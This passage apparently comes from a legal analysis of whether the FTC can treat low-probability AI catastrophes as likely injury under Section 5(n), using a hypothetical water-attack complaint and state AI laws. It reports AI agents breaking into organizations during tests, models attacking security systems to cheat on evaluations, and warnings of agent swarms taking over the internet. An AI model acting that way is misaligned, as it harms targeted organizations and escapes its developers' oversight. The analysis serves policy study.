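They are also good evidence that similar break-ins are likely. Suppose a laboratory's agents have broken into two organizations in six months and the laboratory changes nothing. At that rate of four break-ins a year, the chance of at least one in the next year is about 98 percent (1 − e⁻⁴). That would be "likely" even under Chappell's definition, provided the injury was substantial. The laboratory would reply that it has changed something. OpenAI, for example, has delayed its newest model over safety concerns. The FTC would then have to show that the danger continues or rely on the laboratory's past conduct.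 A second break-in would be harder to excuse than the first, as it was for Wyndham.

Inferring a far larger harm from these break-ins is much harder. This kind of inference worked in *Harvester* because the same pressure in the tractors' fuel tanks caused both the harmless incidents and the serious burns, so each harmless incident was also evidence about how often people would be burned. Reports of flat tires, however many, would not have been evidence about the danger of fire.

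Some warnings about AI describe a larger version of what happened at Hugging Face. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Agents that escape from a test and attack a company are some evidence for this, because the larger harm would also begin with agents escaping the developer's control. The break-ins provide less evidence about whether agents could take the other steps required, which are overcoming much stronger defenses, avoiding being shut down and doing lasting damage.

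Other warnings are instead about people with ill intent who use AI as a weapon. Keith quotes one from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who said that AI is powerful enough "to drive events that cause a billion deaths". An agent's break-in during a test shows that the model is good at hacking, which a criminal could exploit, but not that criminals can get the model to help them or that it could help them with some other weapon. Evidence about how well the safeguards stop malicious users would be more relevant.

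Ferguson's description of the incidents also affects this argument. The Associated Press describes agents "going beyond human instructions", while Ferguson said that reviews of the records showed the agents following their instructions. His version makes it easier to hold the developer responsible. But if the agents did as they were told, a developer could prevent the next incident by giving better instructions, and the break-ins would be weaker evidence that AI systems might escape human control.

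Both descriptions could be true of the same incident. An agent told to get a high score on a test might break into the computer that holds the answers. It would be following its instruction in a way the developer did not want, and better instructions might not prevent this, because nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. The FTC would need records of what the agents were told and what they did, which are presumably among the materials it has requested.

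Even when the mechanism is the same, the break-ins may raise the probability of a larger harm without making it likely. Suppose that before the break-ins there was a 20 percent chance that a laboratory's controls were weak, and that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 500 with weak controls and one in 50,000 with strong ones. Suppose also that the chance of a break-in was 90 percent under weak controls and 10 percent under strong ones.

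- Before a break-in, the chance of a disaster is about one in 2,400 a year.
- After one, the chance that the controls are weak rises from 20 percent to about 69 percent, and the chance of a disaster rises to about one in 720 a year.

On these invented figures, the break-in more than triples the chance of a disaster. That could well justify stronger controls, but few people would call a disaster "likely" when its chance is one in 720.

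## A test complaint over a low-probability AI catastrophe

No court seems to have ruled on an unfairness claim over an AI disaster that has not happened. A hypothetical complaint helps show where a real one would succeed or fail under the tests from the earlier cases.

### The complaint

Suppose a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. The company has also built a classifier, a second program that reads each request and blocks answers that would help someone attack a water plant's controls. Its engineers recommend using the classifier, but it slows the model down, so the company releases the model without it. Nobody has reported any misuse.

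The FTC alleges that releasing the model without the classifier is unfair, because a criminal could use the model to contaminate a city's drinking water and seriously injure a million people. Assume that:

- without the classifier, the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year
- with the classifier, it is 1 in 50,000 a year
- running the classifier costs $20 million a year

These numbers are invented, and the FTC would struggle to find real ones.

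Much of the case would go well for the FTC. *Wyndham* supports holding a company responsible for crimes it could foresee, and people can't reasonably avoid drinking tap water. Most victims would never have used the model, but Section 5(n) refers to consumers rather than the company's customers. The classifier would reduce expected injuries from 100 a year to 20 at a cost of $250,000 per injury prevented, which is reasonable if many of the injuries are grave.

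The FTC would also have to count the legitimate work that the classifier blocks by mistake. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety announcement about the model GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. But the developer's best defense is that a 1-in-10,000 event is not "likely".

### Separate risks and one shared risk

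Compare the water attack with a more ordinary danger. A company sells a million phone chargers, and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per year of badly burning its owner. Then:

expected injuries = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

chance of at least one injury = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰

The chance that nobody gets burned is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. In about 95 percent of years, the chargers would burn between 80 and 120 people.

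The water attack also has an expected toll of 100 injuries a year, but it would injure everyone at once or nobody at all.

| | Chargers | Water attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected injuries per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one injury in a year | Almost 100 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Injuries in a typical year | About 100 | 0 |

The simplest sliding scale treats the two alike because expected harm is an average that doesn't depend on how the injuries are grouped. Over 10,000 years, the chargers would burn about a million people, roughly 100 a year. In the same period, the attack would happen once on average and injure a million people in a day.

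The ordinary sense of "likely" is about whether something will happen. In that sense, the chargers are likely to burn someone this year, but a criminal is not likely to poison the water, because the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 a year.

*Harvester* left open whether injury must be likely for each consumer or only for someone in the group. The answer decides the charger case, because each owner will probably be fine but some owners will certainly get burned. It makes no difference to the water attack, which is unlikely both for each resident and for the city as a whole. Measuring the risk over a longer period hardly changes this. The chance of an attack would be 0.2 percent over the twenty years of a typical FTC order, and would reach 50 percent only after about 6,900 years.

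The two risks also leave very different evidence. After one year of charger sales, the FTC could count about 100 injured people and estimate the injury rate fairly accurately. For the water attack, ten years without a disaster would be 99.9 percent likely if the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000, and 99 percent likely if it was 1 in 1,000. Such a record would therefore give the FTC almost no evidence about which figure was right.

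### The complaint under four tests

Chappell's test in LabMD requires a high probability of injury and is easy to apply. The charger complaint meets the test if the FTC may count the owners as a group, and the water complaint fails it.

The result is the same under the Eleventh Circuit's 2016 stay decision, in which the judges doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. Even if the chance of an attack were a hundred times higher, at 1 percent a year, it would still be low.

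Ramirez's test of significant risk gives the FTC its best chance of succeeding, because it takes severity into account and a million serious injuries would be far more harm than anything in LabMD. But the test has no stated minimum probability. Each resident's yearly risk falls between Stevens's two examples in the Benzene case, and over ten years it would reach about one in a thousand, the level he thought might well be significant.

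The developer would reply that it will have replaced the model long before ten years have passed. That is a good reply if people can use the model only through the company's own computers, but not if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because anyone can then keep a copy indefinitely.

The FTC would also have to allege concrete facts, as it failed to do against D-Link and Rytr. It could cite the company's test results, its engineers' advice, and perhaps a similar attack carried out with another company's model. These facts would make the estimate of 1 in 10,000 more believable but not higher. If the FTC leaves the probability vague, a judge like Donato may dismiss the complaint for lack of facts, but if it alleges the exact figure, a judge who agrees with the 2016 stay decision may dismiss it because the figure is so low.

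The FTC could try to avoid the problem by arguing, as in *Kochava*, that the danger is itself a present injury. But Kochava had allegedly sold people's private information, whereas the city's residents have not lost any privacy. If they don't know about the danger, they haven't spent any money to protect themselves either.

### What "cannot rule out" proves

A real complaint would need evidence about each step towards the disaster:

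yearly risk = chance that someone attempts an attack × chance that the model gives them the help they need × chance that the attack then succeeds and hurts many people

The evidence available in 2026 is mostly about the second step. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets thresholds for several kinds of danger. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

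OpenAI's public position on Astra changed quickly:

- On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this threshold.
- On August 18, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.
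- On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did meet it.
- On September 3, it released the model with added protections, which it described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

By itself, "cannot rule out" describes a possibility. A doctor who can't rule out cancer may think the chance is 2 percent or 60 percent. The August 7 announcement indicated a little more than a possibility, because OpenAI based it on strong test performance and expert opinion, and paused some internal work on the model. The company evidently thought the chance was high enough to justify an expensive precaution. But it gave no probability, and a careful company will use the phrase even when the chance is well under half.

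By September 1 the evidence was much stronger. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. A court could reasonably find from this that Astra probably had the dangerous ability.

But Section 5(n) requires the injury itself to be likely, so it isn't enough that a model probably has the ability. Suppose a model with the ability creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of the water attack each year, and a model without it creates none.

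- If there is a 30 percent chance that the model has the ability, the yearly risk is about 1 in 33,000.
- If there is a 95 percent chance, the yearly risk is about 1 in 10,500.

On these assumed figures, the later finding triples the risk of an attack, but an attack remains very unlikely. The finding would help the FTC more on other points, because a developer that had announced such a result could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable or that it saw no need for protections.

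The developer could also cite parts of an announcement like OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and noted that its published results came from a version with special access for defensive work, not the version most customers get. In a case against OpenAI, the FTC would have to show what the ordinary version could do. The hypothetical developer's defense would be weaker because it left out the safeguard.

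### How well a safeguard works

*Path to Astra* also contains the kind of figure the FTC would need about the safeguard. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

The difference may be smaller for a determined criminal. If attempts succeed independently, someone who tries ten times would get through at least once about 59 percent of the time with Astra and 99.5 percent with Sol. Real attempts are probably not independent, and the company might close the account first. An expert for the FTC would have to address both points before telling a judge how much a classifier reduces the risk.

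Other tests measure how often a model misbehaves without any criminal involved. OpenAI gave models difficult hacking tasks and planted bait that would let them cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol took the bait in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Such a rate is closer to a probability than is a finding that a model can do something. But how much a result of zero rules out depends on the number of tests. If OpenAI ran 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

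### Government tests and expert forecasts

In August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and some AI safety organizations test Astra. A government evaluator has less reason than the developer to play down a danger, so a judge might trust its results more. But like the developer, it would be measuring what the model can do. Intelligence and police agencies know more about who might want to poison a water supply, though they may not want to say what they know in court.

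Expert forecasts could, in principle, cover all the steps at once. The best-known warnings from 2026, such as Amodei's about a swarm of agents and Gates's about a billion deaths, describe what AI could do but give no probability. Even a numerical forecast, such as a hypothetical expert panel's estimate of a 5 percent chance that someone will use AI to injure a million people within the next twenty years, would need a lot of adjustment before it applied to one company.

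- Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 390 a year.
- If twenty models are equally likely to be the one involved, it is about 1 in 7,800 a year for each model.
- If the missing safeguard would have stopped half of the attacks, leaving it out adds about 1 in 16,000 a year.

The last figure matters most because the FTC is challenging the release without the safeguard. The developer would ask where the 5 percent came from. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened, but nobody can check forecasts of AI disasters that way. A judge might therefore accept the panel as evidence that serious people worry about the danger, but not rely on its number.

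### Two specific prohibitions and a vague command

If the FTC won, it would have to write an order that a court could enforce. The Eleventh Circuit vacated the LabMD order in 2018 because it did not tell the company specifically what to do. Here are three possible terms for the hypothetical case:

1. The company must not offer Model X, or any model it trains from Model X, unless Classifier A examines every request and the company blocks every answer that Classifier A flags.
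2. The company must not offer Model X in any month after Classifier A has flagged fewer than 95 percent of the requests in Test Set B. An outside laboratory must keep the test set secret and run the test monthly.
3. The company must maintain reasonable safeguards against catastrophic misuse of its models.

A judge could enforce term 1 by looking at the company's records and term 2 by looking at the laboratory's results. Term 3 has the same defect as the LabMD order, because experts could disagree about whether reasonable safeguards include, for example, checking customers' identities.

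The specific terms also have weaknesses. Without term 2, the company could satisfy term 1 with a classifier that flags almost nothing. The test set will go out of date as criminals find new methods, so the FTC would have to ask for changes to the order. The company could also build a new model from scratch, which neither term covers.

The FTC could cover new models by extending the order to any model that reaches the company's own Critical threshold. But experts could disagree about whether a model can break into "many" well-defended systems, so part of the vagueness would return. A clearer order would apply as soon as the company states in writing that it cannot rule out the Critical level. Such an order would have covered Astra from August 7, 25 days before OpenAI decided that the model met the threshold. But it would also give the company a reason not to write the statement.

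Careful drafting can make an order specific enough to enforce, but the order is still invalid if the FTC has not proved a likely injury.

### The state AI laws

*Corpay* rejected Tjoflat's requirement of a well-established legal policy, but a court elsewhere could still adopt it. Even where such a policy isn't required, the FTC may use one as evidence. Three states have recently passed laws about catastrophic AI risk that might qualify as well-established policy.

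California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

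All three use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical".

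The definition fits a shared risk much better than Section 5(n) does. The water attack might count, but a million separate charger burns would not, because they are not a single incident. The laws don't define "material". In securities law, courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. If a state court read "material risk" the same way, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million injuries could easily qualify.

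That makes the definition a poor guide to "likely", and the history of New York's RAISE Act strengthens the point. The Act originally required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, but the amended version dropped those words, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The Forum's earlier *California's SB 53* had called that standard narrower than California's. Another Illinois bill, on the Illinois General Assembly's website, refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which seems lower still. State lawmakers thus had several ways to describe an improbable disaster, and none of the wordings they enacted was "likely". The developer could cite this in its favor, though the choices of state lawmakers in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1994.

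The developer could also question whether the definition covers the water attack. For cyberattacks, it includes only those a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The attack is probably covered if a criminal gives the model a goal and leaves it to do the rest, but probably not if the criminal directs each step. The definition has no such limit for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

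The larger obstacle is that none of the three laws directly prohibits a developer from creating a catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about the risks. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. The original version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version does not.

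Releasing a model without a classifier is therefore illegal under these laws only if the company's own framework called for one, in which case the FTC could point to a legal duty that the company had broken. Otherwise, the most useful passage for the FTC is a statement of purpose in SB 53, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats. It calls for developers to take "due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". This resembles a sliding scale, but it states what the lawmakers hoped for and imposes no duty. The developer could also argue that a policy found in three new state laws is hardly well established.

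The laws may be more valuable to the FTC as a source of evidence. Large developers must send California and New York authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California may pass incident reports on to the federal government. The engrossed Illinois bill, which predates the text the governor signed, starts the audits in 2028 and requires the auditor to describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. If the FTC had such records, it might finally be able to estimate how much a missing safeguard matters.

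### A broken safety promise

The FTC's easiest case would be for deception. If the developer had published a framework promising never to release a model with this ability unless the classifier was running, the FTC would have to show that the promise was false and likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. As in *D-Link*, it would not have to show that injury was likely.

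The wording of the promise would matter a lot. OpenAI's statement that it *believes* its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk would be hard to disprove, because the FTC would have to show that the company didn't believe it or had no good basis for it. OpenAI also stated that it had added monitoring to all of Astra's use of tools for outside customers. The FTC could check that statement against the company's records.

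The developer's best answer would be that customers did not care about the model's safeguards. Someone who uses the model to write emails probably did not choose it for its protections against attacks on water plants. A hospital or bank might have chosen it for that reason, since weak safeguards could harm it. The FTC would want to find such customers before suing.

A deception case also protects the public only to the extent of what the company promised. The state laws require large developers to publish a framework, but a developer can write a weak one, or change it later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the FTC only ordered the company to stop making the false claim, the company could comply by deleting the promise and leaving the classifier off. The FTC would need to negotiate broader terms, as it did with D-Link.

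State officials could bring a similar case. All three state laws ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to it. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A twenty-year FTC order could matter more to the company than either penalty.

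### Stopping a release in court

An in-house FTC case can take years, and the model might be obsolete before the case ended. The FTC could instead ask a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b), which applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. "About to" refers to when the violation occurs, not when the injury does, so it wouldn't help the FTC argue that a risk of future harm counts as injury.

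The leading case on the phrase is *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*. The FTC alleged that the drug company ViroPharma had repeatedly petitioned the government to keep generic versions of Vancocin off the market. The petitioning ended in 2012, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Recent Third Circuit Case Will Impact FTC Enforcement in the Pharmaceutical Space* (2019) notes that the FTC then waited almost five years to sue. By then Shire had bought ViroPharma.

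The FTC argued that there was a "cognizable danger" of similar conduct because Shire still sold other drugs and so had both the incentive and the opportunity, according to Troutman's *Third Circuit Affirms Limit on FTC's Authority to Sue in Federal Court*. The trial judge dismissed the case. Washington Legal Foundation's *Featured Expert Contributor, Antitrust & Competition Policy* (2019) quotes the judge as finding "nothing by way of facts" to suggest that a violation was about to happen.

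The Third Circuit affirmed in February 2019, refusing to "stretch Section 13(b) beyond its clear text" (Justia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc*, 2019). The FTC had also argued before the trial judge that it could get a permanent injunction without meeting the "about to violate" requirement. Jones Day (2019) reported that the FTC lost this argument and did not raise it on appeal.

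The effect on the hypothetical case depends on when the FTC sues.

- **Before the release:** If the company has announced that it will release the model next week without the classifier, the FTC has good evidence that it is about to do so.
- **While the model is on sale:** The company is still engaged in the practice, so *Shire* is no obstacle.
- **After the company has added the classifier:** The FTC would need facts showing that the company was about to remove it. The fact that the company would save money by doing so would not be enough.

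Even in the first two situations, the release must itself be a violation. A court could be certain that the company will release the model next week and still refuse an injunction because the release is not likely to cause injury. *Shire* limits when the FTC can sue but does not lower the probability of injury it must prove. If the company had already added the classifier, the FTC could still bring an in-house case, because the provision for in-house cases covers a company that "has been or is using" an unfair practice.

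### Whether the FTC should act on such a small risk

The FTC's case for acting early is strongest when the first incident would harm many people. The agency can wait until a charger burns its first user and still protect everyone else, but after the first attack on a city's water supply, the whole city has already suffered. Lina Khan has argued that enforcers can already act against dangerous and unvetted AI products. Her argument is especially strong here because the developer might be unable to pay a million victims afterwards.

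Critics have usually objected more to weak evidence than to early action. Even Maureen Ohlhausen, who opposed the D-Link suit, might have accepted a well-documented complaint about mass poisoning, since she wanted the FTC to pursue health and safety risks. Andrew Ferguson's argument in Rytr is harder to answer. He argued that the FTC should hold back because nobody really understands AI's potential. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of 1 in 10,000, but the true figure could as easily be higher as lower.

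A more serious objection is that a sliding scale with no minimum probability would give the agency almost unlimited power over AI. A one-in-10-million annual chance of a billion deaths has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-10-million risk from a one-in-10-billion risk, so the agency could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. Geoffrey Manne and Kristian Stout wanted costs and risks to be compared in data security cases, and that comparison would be even harder to make for a disaster of this kind.

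The FTC would also find it hard to learn from its mistakes. Suppose it issued 100 orders, each against a different 1-in-10,000 yearly risk, and kept them all in force for ten years. The chance that at least one of the disasters would have happened without the orders is about 10 percent. The orders would probably have prevented nothing even if the agency were right about every risk, so it could be wrong about all of them without anybody noticing.

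As in LabMD, errors in the estimate would matter less if the safeguard were very cheap, but the FTC would still have to show that injury was likely.

### A law that does not require an injury

Congress could avoid the problem by prohibiting the practice itself. A driver who runs a red light breaks the law even if the crossing is empty, because lawmakers have already decided that the danger is too great. An AI statute could prohibit companies from releasing a model with certain abilities unless certain safeguards are running. The FTC would then have to prove only that the model had those abilities and that the company had left out the safeguards. Tests like OpenAI's are good evidence of a model's abilities.

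The version of the RAISE Act that New York replaced came close to this, because it would have applied before anyone was hurt. But a court would still have had to decide which risks were "unreasonable", and experts would have disagreed about that, much as they would about what makes a security program "reasonable". A statute that specified the required safeguards would be easier to enforce.

It would also be easier to get wrong. The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the amount of computing doesn't determine how dangerous a model is. A smaller model could be better at hacking than a larger one, which might be harmless. California requires a yearly review of its definitions for this reason. A federal law could let an agency update the list of abilities and safeguards, but Congress would have to decide how much risk justifies an addition.
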